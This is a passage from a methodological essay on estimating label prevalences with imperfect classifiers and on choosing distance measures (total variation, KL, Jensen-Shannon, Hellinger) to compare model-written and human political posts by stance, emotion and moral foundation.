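If researchers know how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake, they can work backwards to the true prevalence. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of posts with the label that the classifier flags, which is the same as recall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of posts without the label that it flags. If the true prevalence is *p*, the classifier flags TPR × *p* of the corpus correctly and FPR × (1 − *p*) wrongly:

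observed prevalence = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the adjusted count:

*p* = (observed prevalence − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.1 and an observed prevalence of 0.45, the corrected prevalence is (0.45 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or 0.5. Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, note that the result can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. An observed prevalence of 0.08 would give −0.03 here, and the usual remedy is to replace it with zero.

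The adjustment becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close, as Moreo, Esuli and Sebastiani (2021) point out in their paper on *QuaPy*, a free software package for estimating prevalence. For authority in the tweets from Congress, DAMF's TPR was 0.97 and its FPR works out at about 0.77. Dividing by the difference of 0.20 multiplies any error in the observed prevalence by five, so an error of two percentage points becomes an error of ten.

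Stance needs a larger version of the same calculation, because it has three values. Researchers measure how often posts of each true stance receive each label, which gives an equation for each observed share:

observed share of "support" = *a* × true support + *b* × true opposition + *c* × true neutrality

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the fractions of each group that the classifier labels as support. Solving the three equations together recovers the true shares. Schumacher and colleagues compared 24 methods of estimating prevalence on 40 datasets. Estimates were less accurate with more than two classes than with two. In that harder case, the methods that handled all the classes together did best, and adjusting each class separately was not competitive.

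The adjustment assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same on the texts researchers want to count as on the texts they used to measure those rates. This is a strong assumption if they measured the rates on human tweets and want to count texts written by a language model.

### Whether errors cancel when both corpora share a classifier

A common defence of classify and count is that researchers use the same classifier on both corpora, so its errors cancel. The formula shows how far this is true. Subtracting one observed prevalence from the other gives

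observed gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

With a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both corpora, true prevalences of 0.5 and 0.2 are measured as 0.45 and 0.24, so the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21. The gap keeps its sign, and equal prevalences would still be measured as equal. For a single label, the partisan baseline shrinks by the same proportion, so the ratio of the model's gap to the partisan gap does not change.

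A distance across several labels is less robust. If TPR − FPR is 0.7 for anger but 0.3 for pessimism, a true gap in pessimism counts for less than half as much as an equal gap in anger. The distance then partly reflects which emotions the classifier detects well.

The defence fails if the rates differ between the corpora. Suppose the FPR is 0.1 on human text and 0.2 on model text, while the TPR is 0.8 on both. If 30% of the posts in each corpus are angry, the observed prevalences are 0.31 and 0.38, a gap of seven points even though the true prevalences are equal. Different rates can also hide a real gap. If only 20% of the model's posts are angry, its observed prevalence is 0.32, almost the same as the 0.31 for human text.

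Error rates do vary this much between corpora. Skorski and Landowska found that when Claude Sonnet 4 labelled texts for care, its false positive rate was 15.2% on Reddit comments and 35.8% on tweets, while its true positive rates were similar, at 94.7% and 92.8%. If 30% of the texts in each corpus expressed care, the model would label 39% of the Reddit comments and 53% of the tweets as expressing it.

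People wrote both of those corpora. Model text has its own style and tone, so a classifier's error rates could easily change there too. The accuracy checks that He and colleagues cite for SpanEmo and DAMF both used human tweets, so some of the distance they found between models and people may come from the classifiers. Measuring how much would require hand-labelled model tweets.

### Counting labels or averaging scores

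Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 for each label, and assign the label if the score passes a threshold such as 0.5. Researchers can count the resulting labels, average the scores over every post, or average them only over posts that received the label. The results can be very different. In this example, each corpus has 100 posts, and every post scores either 0.9 or 0.1 for anger:

| Corpus | Posts scoring 0.9 | Share labelled angry | Average over all posts | Average over angry posts only |
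|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Model | 6 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Averaging the classifier's scores over all posts preserves its uncertainty. Ten posts that each score 0.4 add four to the count, whereas none would count with a threshold of 0.5. This works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 40% of posts scoring 0.4 really are angry. But scores calibrated on one corpus may not be calibrated on another with a different prevalence. The average then needs an adjustment that uses the average scores of posts with and without the label in place of the TPR and FPR, respectively.

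Averaging scores over only the posts that have a label doesn't measure how common the label is. In the table, this average is the same for both corpora even though one has ten times as many angry posts. He and colleagues write that they averaged each emotion's scores "over all tweets with that emotion", and they describe the moral foundations the same way. Taken literally, this measures how confident the classifiers were in the labels they assigned. A model that rarely sounded angry could match people perfectly on this measure, as long as its few angry tweets were obviously angry.

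### Estimating labels that occur together

The adjusted count treats each emotion as a separate yes-or-no label. But some emotions tend to appear together, so a corpus with a lot of anger probably also has a fair amount of disgust. Multi-label quantification, which estimates the prevalence of labels that can occur in the same text, can use these correlations.

One way to use the links between labels is to treat every combination as a separate class, so that "anger and disgust" is distinct from "anger". But eleven emotions have 2,048 possible combinations, most of which would have few or no training examples. *Multi-Label Quantification* (Moreo, Francisco and Sebastiani, 2022) proposed two methods, RQ and LPQ, that take the links into account when turning a classifier's output into prevalences. On 15 datasets, these outperformed every alternative when the classifier also used the links, and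 RQ did best. Methods that used the links beat estimating each label separately by a wide margin.

The improvement may not carry over to model text. A method trained on human posts learns which emotions tend to appear together in those posts. If anger usually appears with disgust in human posts but with optimism in model text, the method could overestimate disgust in the model text. SpanEmo has the same weakness, since it learned from tweets which emotions go together.

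### Correcting with a hand-labelled sample

The safest correction is to label some posts from each corpus by hand. Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, combines these labels with the classifier's:

corrected prevalence = classifier's prevalence in the whole corpus + (human prevalence − classifier's prevalence) in the sample

Suppose a classifier finds anger in 38% of a model's 2,000 posts. Annotators read 200 of them, chosen at random, and find anger in 30%, while the classifier finds it in 39% of the same 200. The classifier overestimates anger by nine points in the sample, so the corrected prevalence is 38 − 9, or 29%.

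*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that this removes the bias because the classifier's results have the same expected value in the sample as in the whole corpus. They therefore cancel on average, leaving an estimate of what the annotators would have found. Unlike the adjusted count, the method doesn't rely on error rates from another corpus, but it does require a separate sample for each corpus. Sampling 200 posts from each of four corpora (liberals, conservatives and a model steered each way) comes to 800 posts per topic.

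A weak classifier can add more noise than information. A later version of the method therefore gives the classifier a weight, λ:

corrected prevalence = human prevalence in the sample + λ × (classifier's prevalence in the whole corpus − its prevalence in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the classifier. The best λ is the covariance between the human and classifier labels divided by the variance of the classifier labels, kept between 0 and 1.

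For a classifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, and a true prevalence of 30%, the best λ is about 0.53. The standard error is then about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the 200 hand labels alone. This reduction is equivalent to labelling about 80 more posts by hand. With λ fixed at 1, the standard error would be 3.3, slightly worse than not using the classifier. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), keeping a language model's probabilities instead of only its top answer can make this kind of correction more precise.

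The idea also works for simulated survey respondents. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) discusses combining a language model's predicted answers with real people's answers to correct the predictions.

A simple random sample will contain few examples of a rare label. If 5% of posts express purity, a sample of 200 will include about ten that do. Design-based supervised learning, a related method, lets researchers sample some posts at a higher rate than others, as long as they know each post's chance of selection. They might hand-label half of the posts the classifier flagged for purity and one in twenty of the rest. Each correction from the flagged group then counts twice and each one from the rest counts twenty times, so the estimate still represents the whole corpus.

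Both methods treat the human labels as correct, which they may not be. Skorski and Landowska estimate that individual annotators missed 52.7% of moral labels on average, compared with 19.4% for the language models they tested. But the annotators were less likely to assign a label wrongly, with an average false positive rate of 10.1% against 16.1%. Annotators should therefore see human and model posts shuffled together, without knowing which is which, and the same number of people should read each post. If one annotator's mark is enough to assign a label, a corpus with five readers per post will appear to have more moral content than one with three.

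## Distances between two distributions that sum to one

Stance is the easiest of the three kinds of label to compare, because its shares already sum to one and the standard formulas apply without any adjustment. Suppose that 60% of real conservatives' posts about a policy support it, 30% oppose it and 10% are neutral, while a model steered to write as a conservative produces 50%, 30% and 20%:

| | Support | Oppose | Neutral |
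|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Model text | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Difference | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |

The model writes too many neutral posts and too few supportive ones. Researchers could correctly report a distance of 0.01, 0.04, 0.1 or 0.2 from these figures, depending on the formula. In the formulas below, *pᵢ* is the share of real posts with label *i*, *qᵢ* is the share of model posts with that label, and Σ means a sum over all labels.

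### Manhattan, total variation and Euclidean distance

The Manhattan distance adds up the differences and ignores their signs. Total variation is half of that. The Euclidean distance squares the differences before adding them, then takes the square root:

Manhattan distance = Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*| = 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2

total variation = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*| = 0.1

Euclidean distance = √(Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)²) = √(0.01 + 0 + 0.01) = 0.141

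Because the shares sum to one, a post with the wrong label makes one share too large and another too small, so the Manhattan distance counts it twice. Total variation corrects for this by halving the Manhattan distance. A total variation of 0.1 means that 10 of every 100 model posts would need a different label to match the label shares in the real text.

Total variation also determines how accurately someone can guess which collection a post came from by seeing only its stance. If a coin toss selects one of the two collections and a post is drawn from it at random, a total variation of 0.1 means that the best possible guessing strategy is right (1 + 0.1) / 2, or 55%, of the time.

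Some researchers divide the Manhattan distance by the number of labels and call the result the absolute error. In this example, it is 0.2 / 3, or 0.067. If the same ten points moved between two of eleven emotions, it would be 0.018, so absolute errors for stance and emotion are not comparable.

The Euclidean distance gives more weight to one large difference than to several small ones. If one label loses 0.2 and another gains all of it, the distance is 0.283. If four labels gain 0.05 each instead, the distance is 0.224. The Manhattan distance is 0.4 in both cases.

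This weighting can give strange results. Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024) give an example with six labels in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*. The true shares are 0.3 for the fifth label and 0.7 for the sixth. One prediction puts everything on the fifth label. Another spreads everything evenly over the first four, which nobody chose, yet its Euclidean distance from the truth is smaller (0.911 against 0.990). The Manhattan distance sensibly ranks the first prediction as closer, at 1.4 against 2.

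### KL divergence and its two directions

KL divergence compares the shares by their ratio instead of their difference. Using natural logarithms (ln),

KL(real‖model) = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.040

KL(model‖real) = Σ *qᵢ* ln(*qᵢ* / *pᵢ*) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.047

Single terms can be negative, as the neutral term is in the first line, but the total never is.

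The two results differ because each ratio is multiplied by the share in the first distribution. KL(real‖model) is large when real people often say something that the model rarely says, so it mainly penalises omissions. KL(model‖real) is large when the model often says something that real people rarely say. In the stance example, the second figure is higher because the label that the model overuses is the rarest one in the real text.

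The direction can decide which of two models looks better. Here both models are compared with the same real text as before:

| | Support | Oppose | Neutral | KL(real‖model) | KL(model‖real) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.145 | 0.072 | 0.09 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.20 |

Model A almost never writes a neutral post, and model B writes three times as many as it should. Model B is closer to real text when the distance is measured in the first direction, and model A is closer in the second. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) similarly warns that, for survey answers, reversing the order of the human and model distributions could change the conclusion about whether a model represents human opinion.

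A study that uses KL divergence should state which direction it uses and why. KL(real‖model) is better for detecting when a model leaves out part of what conservatives say, and KL(model‖real) is better for detecting when it attributes to them things they don't say.

KL divergence is popular partly because researchers who compare two language models directly can conveniently estimate it from the models' own probabilities. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains that they can add up the expected divergence at each token to get the divergence for a whole text. This convenience doesn't extend to stance labels, which a classifier assigns after the text is finished.

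### How smoothing decides the result at zeros

If the model writes some neutral posts and the real collection contains none, KL(model‖real) is infinite, because the formula divides by zero. KL(real‖model) is infinite in the opposite case, when some real posts have a label that no model post has. Researchers usually avoid this by smoothing, or replacing the zero with a small positive number, but the number they choose can affect the result more than the data does.

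Take a label with a model share of 0.05 and a real share of zero. Its contribution to KL(model‖real) is 0.05 × ln(0.05 / replacement):

| Replacement for zero | Contribution to KL(model‖real) |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.20 |
| 0.0005 (half a post in 1,000) | 0.23 |
| 0.000005 (half a post in 100,000) | 0.46 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.00 |

The whole stance example came to 0.047. One label with a 5% share adds about four times that much with the largest replacement and about 21 times that much with the smallest.

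Sebastiani ties the replacement to the sample size. For a sample of *N* texts, he adds ε = 1/(2*N*), or half a text, to every label's share and rescales the shares to sum to one:

smoothed share = (share + ε) / (1 + ε × number of labels)

Adding half a count is easier to defend than adding an arbitrary 10⁻¹⁰, since a label that is absent from 1,000 posts could easily have a true share of 1 in 2,000. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026), which compares the solutions that people and models choose for the same puzzles, also adds half a count wherever it needs logarithms of the shares. But the result depends on the size of the collection. With 100,000 real posts instead of 1,000, the absent label's contribution to the distance doubles, even though the observed shares are the same.

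No smoothing rule removes this problem. A label missing from a sample may be rare or may never occur, and KL divergence is very different in the two cases. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* notes that for this reason nobody can, in general, estimate KL to a chosen precision from a finite sample. Total variation needs no smoothing, and the same label adds 0.025 to it, half of the label's 0.05 share.

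### Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger distance

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the zeros by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, *m*. In the stance example, the midpoint is (0.55, 0.3, 0.15):

Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ KL(real‖*m*) + ½ KL(model‖*m*) = ½ (0.0117 + 0.0099) = 0.0108

The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays the same if the two distributions are swapped. It compares each distribution with their midpoint, which is zero only where both distributions are zero, so the formula never divides a positive share by zero. A label with shares of 0.05 and zero adds ½ × 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.017, and the zero doesn't need to be replaced with a small positive value.

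The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, here 0.104. Like total variation, but unlike the divergence, it satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from liberals to conservatives can't exceed the distance from liberals to the model plus the distance from the model to conservatives. This property matters for anyone who wants to describe a model as lying between the two sides.

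The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the shares:

Hellinger distance = √(½ Σ (√*pᵢ* − √*qᵢ*)²) = 0.104

It also works when some labels have zero probability, and it gives extra weight to differences in rare labels. When two distributions are close, it nearly equals the Jensen-Shannon distance in natural logarithms, so there is little reason to report both.

Here is every measure for the same two distributions. Base-2 logarithms give results in bits:

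| Measure | Value | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| KL(real‖model), natural logs | 0.040 | none |
| KL(model‖real), natural logs | 0.047 | none |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, natural logs | 0.011 | 0.693 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, base 2 | 0.016 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, natural logs | 0.104 | 0.833 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, base 2 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.104 | 1 |
| Total variation | 0.100 | 1 |
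| Euclidean distance | 0.141 | 1.414 |
| Manhattan distance | 0.200 | 2 |

### Two traps in reported Jensen-Shannon values

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is easily confused with its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance. Two papers may report "Jensen-Shannon" values of 0.104 and 0.016 for identical data. Readers can't rely on the name to tell which measure was used, because some papers write "divergence" and print the distance.

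Rizzi and colleagues provide an example. They compare the distributions (0.9, 0.1), (0.7, 0.3) and (1, 0), and their formula for Jensen-Shannon divergence has no square root. Calculating the three values from that formula with natural logarithms gives different numbers from the ones they print:

| Pair | Divergence | Its square root | Printed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) | 0.0324 | 0.1801 | 0.1801 |
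| (0.9, 0.1) and (1, 0) | 0.0360 | 0.1897 | 0.1897 |
| (0.7, 0.3) and (1, 0) | 0.1173 | 0.3425 | 0.3425 |

The printed values are therefore distances. A likely explanation is that they were computed with SciPy, a widely used Python library whose Jensen-Shannon function returns the square root of the divergence, using natural logarithms unless the user specifies another base. The difference affects their conclusion that the divergence satisfies the triangle inequality. The divergences between these three distributions violate it, because 0.0324 + 0.0360 is less than 0.1173, but the square roots satisfy it.

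Readers can also misinterpret a value if they don't know the base of the logarithm. Switching from natural to base-2 logarithms multiplies the divergence by 1.44 and the distance by 1.20, which raises the maximum of both to 1. A divergence of 0.6 is close to the maximum of 0.69 in natural logarithms but well short of the maximum in base 2.

A reader can sometimes rule out a logarithm base from a paper's other figures. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares the labels that models and people gave to political speech. For its combined models, it reports a total variation of 0.49 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.39, but its formula gives no base. In natural logarithms, the divergence can't exceed 0.693 times the total variation, which would be 0.34. So the figure of 0.39 is either a base-2 divergence or the square root of a natural-log one,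 and a reader can't tell which from the two published numbers. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* states both the square root and the base in one line.

Readers can convert a single value between divergence and distance if they know which one it is, but they can't convert an average. If the divergence is 0.01 on one topic and 0.09 on another, the average divergence is 0.05. The distances are the square roots, 0.1 and 0.3, and their average is 0.2. Squaring that average gives 0.04 instead of 0.05.

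The square root also changes how large an improvement looks. Suppose developers adjust the model in the stance example so that it produces (0.55, 0.3, 0.15), which halves its difference from the real text on every label. Total variation falls by 50% and the Jensen-Shannon distance by 47%, but the divergence falls by 72%, because for small differences it grows roughly with the square of the difference.

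### Sebastiani's axioms

Sebastiani proposed eight properties for judging how well a measure compares an estimated set of prevalences with the true one:

- **Identity:** the score is zero only for a perfect match.
- **Non-negativity:** the score is never below zero.
- **Monotonicity:** the score rises if the estimate moves further from the truth on two labels, too low on one and too high on the other by the same amount.
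- **Independence:** if two estimates agree on some labels, only the remaining labels decide which estimate is better.
- **Maximum:** the worst possible score is the same for every true distribution and every number of labels.
- **Impartiality:** estimating a share too high is as bad as estimating it too low by the same amount.
- **Relativity:** an error of a given size counts for more when the label is rarer.
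- **Absoluteness:** an error of a given size counts the same however common the label is.

The last two are mutually exclusive, and Sebastiani argues that the right one depends on the use. For causes of death, estimating 1.01% when the truth is 0.01% could suggest an epidemic that doesn't exist, while estimating 11% when the truth is 10% is a minor error. For an airline estimating how many passengers won't turn up, a five-point error affects the same number of seats whether the true share is 10% or 20%.

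All nine measures that Sebastiani examined have the first four properties. KL divergence has none of the others. His examples, with the truth as the first distribution, show what this means in practice:

- If the true share of a label is 20%, an estimate of 25% scores 0.0070 and an estimate of 15% scores 0.0090, so KL is not impartial.
- With smoothing for a million texts, the worst possible estimate scores 14.3 when the true shares are 1% and 99%, but 6.7 when they are 49% and 51%.
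- Overestimating a label by 50 points scores 0.534 if its true share is 20% and 0.549 if it is 25%. An equal error should count for more on the rarer label under relativity and the same under absoluteness, and KL does neither.

Sebastiani also points out that KL values vary widely between good estimates. In a sample of 1,000 texts where 1% carry a label, an estimate of 2% is a hundred times further from the truth than an estimate of 1.01%, but its KL divergence is more than 6,000 times as large. When researchers average KL divergence over many topics, the topic with the worst match can therefore determine nearly the whole result.

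Absolute error does much better, lacking only the maximum and relativity properties. The same is true of total variation, which is absolute error multiplied by a constant for a given number of labels. The missing maximum is a minor problem for stance. If the real shares are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with neutral last, a model gets furthest from them by writing only neutral posts, which gives a total variation of 0.9. If the real shares were a third each, the largest possible total variation would be 0.67.

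Researchers who want relativity can use relative absolute error, which divides each difference by the true share before averaging. In the stance example it is (0.167 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.39, and most of that comes from the neutral label. The measure does not satisfy the maximum or absoluteness properties, and it can again require dividing by zero.

None of the nine measures has all the properties, even if only one of the two conflicting properties is required. Rescaling absolute error so that its maximum is always 1 removes its absoluteness. Sebastiani considers a fixed maximum the best property to give up.

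The axioms have influenced practice. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2021) announced a competition in estimating prevalence that used only absolute error and relative absolute error. The organisers rejected KL because it treats overestimates and underestimates differently and because extreme values easily dominate it. Sebastiani was one of the organisers, so this is hardly independent support for the axioms.

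The axioms also don't require symmetry, because they concern an estimate and a truth. Symmetry matters when comparing posts by liberals and conservatives, since neither collection is the truth. Sebastiani did not examine Jensen-Shannon or Hellinger distance. Jensen-Shannon divergence fails his test of impartiality. For a true share of 20%, it is 0.0018 when the estimate is 25% and 0.0022 when the estimate is 15%.

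### Re-ranking the teams in a competition

Rizzi and colleagues went further and tested whether the choice of measure changes real results. They used *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition in which teams predicted how annotators would divide over questions such as whether a text was offensive. The organisers ranked the teams by cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *qᵢ* = KL(real‖model) + entropy of the real distribution

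The entropy of the real distribution measures how divided the annotators were, so it is the same for every team. Ranking teams by cross-entropy therefore gives the same order as ranking them by KL(real‖model), and the findings apply to both.

The researchers ranked the teams again with other measures. These are averages over the competition's four datasets:

| Measures compared | Teams whose rank changed | Average change in places |
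|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy and Manhattan | 79% | 2.1 |
| Cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon | 75% | 2.0 |
| Cross-entropy and Euclidean | 73% | 2.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon and Euclidean | 23% | 0.4 |
| Manhattan and Jensen-Shannon | 21% | 0.4 |
| Manhattan and Euclidean | 2% | 0.1 |

Switching to cross-entropy or KL changed the teams' ranks far more than switching among the other measures, though most teams moved only a couple of places. Total variation would give the same ranks as Manhattan distance. The choice of measure probably matters less when researchers compare whole collections of posts. The measures differ most when shares are zero or one, which is common when a handful of annotators label a text because they often agree completely. In thousands of posts about a contested policy, a stance will rarely be entirely absent.

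Smoothing may also explain some of the re-ranking. In one of the paper's examples, the true shares are (0.9, 0.1), and a prediction of (1, 0) has a cross-entropy of 2.76, while (0.7, 0.3) has 0.44. The value of 2.76 implies that the zero was replaced with 10⁻¹². Replacing it with 0.001 would lower the cross-entropy to 0.69.

Rizzi and colleagues also tested the measures against a list of desirable properties in the two-class case. Manhattan and Euclidean distance passed every test, while Jensen-Shannon divergence failed three. Cross-entropy passed only two tests: smoothing keeps it bounded, and for any given true distribution it is lowest when the prediction matches exactly.

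Two of those three failures deserve less weight than they seem to. One test, "fair penalization", requires that a larger absolute error get a worse score. In the example above, (1, 0) is off by 0.1 and (0.7, 0.3) by 0.2, but (1, 0) gets the worse Jensen-Shannon value, 0.190 compared with 0.180. This is a failure only if absolute error is the right standard. Someone who thinks erasing a 10% minority is worse than tripling it would prefer the Jensen-Shannon order.

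The other doubtful test is "transitivity", which no sensible measure should have to pass. It requires that if prediction *q* is closer to the truth than prediction *r* is, then *q* and *r* are closer to each other than *r* is to the truth. Manhattan distance also fails this test, although the paper says it passes. Suppose the true share of one of two labels is 0.5, *q* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.8. The Manhattan distances from the truth are 0.4 and 0.6, but *q* and *r* are 1.0 apart because they err in opposite directions.

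The researchers had doubts about using their preferred measures with more than two classes. In one example, the true shares are (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8), and the predictions are (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4) and (0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4). Both predictions have a Manhattan distance of 0.8 from the true shares, but only the first gives the largest share to the class that is actually most common. They concluded that comparisons with several classes need a new measure.

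Total variation over the three stance classes does not show whether the leading stance has changed. Suppose 45% of real posts support a policy and 40% oppose it. A model with 50% support and 35% opposition and a model with 40% support and 45% opposition both have a total variation of 0.05 from the real posts, but the second has reversed which side is ahead. That could matter to someone who uses the model to predict majority opinion, and reporting the most common stance separately is enough to reveal it. For a general comparison of two collections, a measure that jumped whenever a narrow lead reversed would be worse.

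The competition's next edition adopted part of the advice. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance for unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for rating scales. They found the new measures intuitive and robust, but the change did not produce one undisputed winner. In *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025) tested five ways of modelling annotators on the same four datasets and found that the best one depended on the measure.

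### Jensen-Shannon or total variation

For stance, the realistic options are Jensen-Shannon distance and total variation. Both are symmetric, have an upper limit and are defined even when a label has zero probability. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) contrasts total variation's direct interpretation as a probability with Jensen-Shannon's interpretation as information. In base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average information, in bits, that one label gives about which collection it came from, when both collections are equally likely. Identifying the collection with certainty takes one bit, and a stance label in the main example provides 0.016 bits on average.

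The best argument for Jensen-Shannon is that it responds to the near-disappearance of a rare label. Compare two more models with real text of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1):

| | Support | Oppose | Neutral | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance, base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| Model D | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.182 |

Model C has moved nine points from support to opposition. Model D has moved nine points from neutral to support, leaving almost no neutral posts. Total variation is the same for both, but the Jensen-Shannon distance is more than twice as large for D. D is the more worrying result if the question is whether a model reduces a political side to its most committed members.

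The reason for choosing the Jensen-Shannon distance is its sensitivity to rare labels, but these are also the hardest labels to measure. Suppose that a classifier finds 80% of neutral posts and wrongly labels 5% of the others as neutral. True neutral shares of 10% and 1% would then appear as 12.5% and 5.75%. If we compare only neutral posts with all others, these errors reduce total variation by 25% and the Jensen-Shannon distance by 44%. Label errors can therefore remove much of the added sensitivity. In small samples, a few posts can also change a rare label's share severalfold.

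Total variation is easy to understand. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test how well 45 models predict groups of people's answers to multiple-choice questions, and argues that it gives a more direct sense of the largest possible error in the probabilities than Jensen-Shannon divergence does. A total variation of 0.10 means that ten posts in a hundred would need a different stance for the two distributions to match. A reader can check this against the data, which is not true of a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.016 bits.

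Total variation treats models C and D as equally far from real text, which is an obvious objection to using it. With three stances, printing the share of each one easily solves this problem and also shows whether the model is too neutral or not neutral enough. No distance can show that, because all distances discard the direction of the difference. With many labels and dozens of topics, few readers will study every share, so a measure that flags vanishing labels is more useful.

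The choice between total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence often makes little difference. When Hu and colleagues checked their results with Jensen-Shannon divergence, its correlation with total variation was 0.92, but GPT-4.1 fell from third to fifth among eight model versions. It was slightly ahead of two DeepSeek models by total variation (0.209 against 0.211 and 0.216) and slightly behind them by Jensen-Shannon divergence (0.070 against 0.069 for both). A lead that is this small and reverses with the choice of measure is a poor reason to prefer one model.

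A large difference is more likely to hold when the measure changes. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, GPT, Claude and Gemini were closer to one another than any of them was to people under total variation, Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger distance. For stance, I would report total variation as the main figure with the three shares beside it, and add the Jensen-Shannon distance in base 2 if a rare stance matters to the question.

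## Multi-label counts: what normalising them discards, and how to compare them without it

Emotion and moral-foundation prevalences rarely sum to one, so researchers usually normalise them before applying the distances used for stance. He and colleagues (2023) did this before calculating KL(model‖real). Researchers can also do it without noticing, because SciPy's Jensen-Shannon function divides its inputs by their totals.

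The resulting shares describe label assignments instead of posts, and this change of unit discards information that a comparison may need.

### What normalising discards

Suppose that researchers label real conservative posts, and posts by two models, for three emotions:

| Prevalence | Anger | Fear | Optimism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
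| Model B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Model A expresses every emotion half as often as real people do. Dividing its prevalences by their sum, 0.50, gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, which are exactly the real shares, so any distance between the two is zero. Model B's prevalences already sum to one, so normalising doesn't change them, and their total variation distance from the real shares is 0.10. A therefore ranks as closer to real people than B after normalising.

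Comparing the prevalences directly reverses the order:

mean absolute difference for A = (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.167

mean absolute difference for B = (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.067

The alignment score that He and colleagues used in 2024 is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, so with normalised shares A would get the highest possible score of 1. That score is wrong if the question is whether a model reproduces the tone of partisan discourse, because A's posts are far calmer than the real ones. This matters in practice because model text is often milder than what people write.

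Normalising also discards posts with no label. They add nothing to any count, so a model could write another 1,000 unemotional posts without changing its shares. Prevalences do limit what proportion of posts can be unlabelled. Model A's prevalences sum to 0.50, so at least 50% of its posts express none of the three emotions, and at most 70% do, because 30% are angry.

Normalised shares don't show which labels occur together either, and here the original prevalences are no better. The next table gives one way in which 100 posts from each source could produce the prevalences above. It adds a model C, which has the same prevalences as real text:

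| Emotions in the post | Real text | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger only | 40 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Anger and fear | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Fear only | 10 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Optimism only | 10 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| None | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 |

A third of the angry posts in the real text are also fearful. None of Model C's posts are both angry and fearful, and none are unemotional, yet its prevalences and shares match the real ones exactly. The real prevalences sum to one only because the number of posts with two emotions happens to equal the number with none, at 20 each.

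### How one label moves all the others

Normalised shares have to sum to one, so a rise in one label lowers the rest. Suppose that a model matches real text on anger and fear but expresses optimism in 50% of its posts instead of 10%. Its prevalences now total 1.40:

| Normalised share | Anger | Fear | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Over-optimistic model | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
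| Difference | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.26 |

The model writes angry posts exactly as often as real people do, but its anger share is 17 points too low. Normalising can even reverse the sign of a difference. If a model's prevalences are 0.70 for anger and 0.60 and 0.30 for the other two labels, 70% of its posts are angry, compared with 60% of real posts. But its anger share is only 0.44, so anyone who read shares as prevalences would conclude that too few of its posts are angry.

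Normalising also spreads labelling errors from one category to the others. DAMF labelled nearly 80% of tweets from Congress as containing authority, when the true figure was about 10%. The extra labels would have lowered the normalised shares of care, fairness and every other category, even if DAMF had labelled those perfectly.

### Aitchison distance

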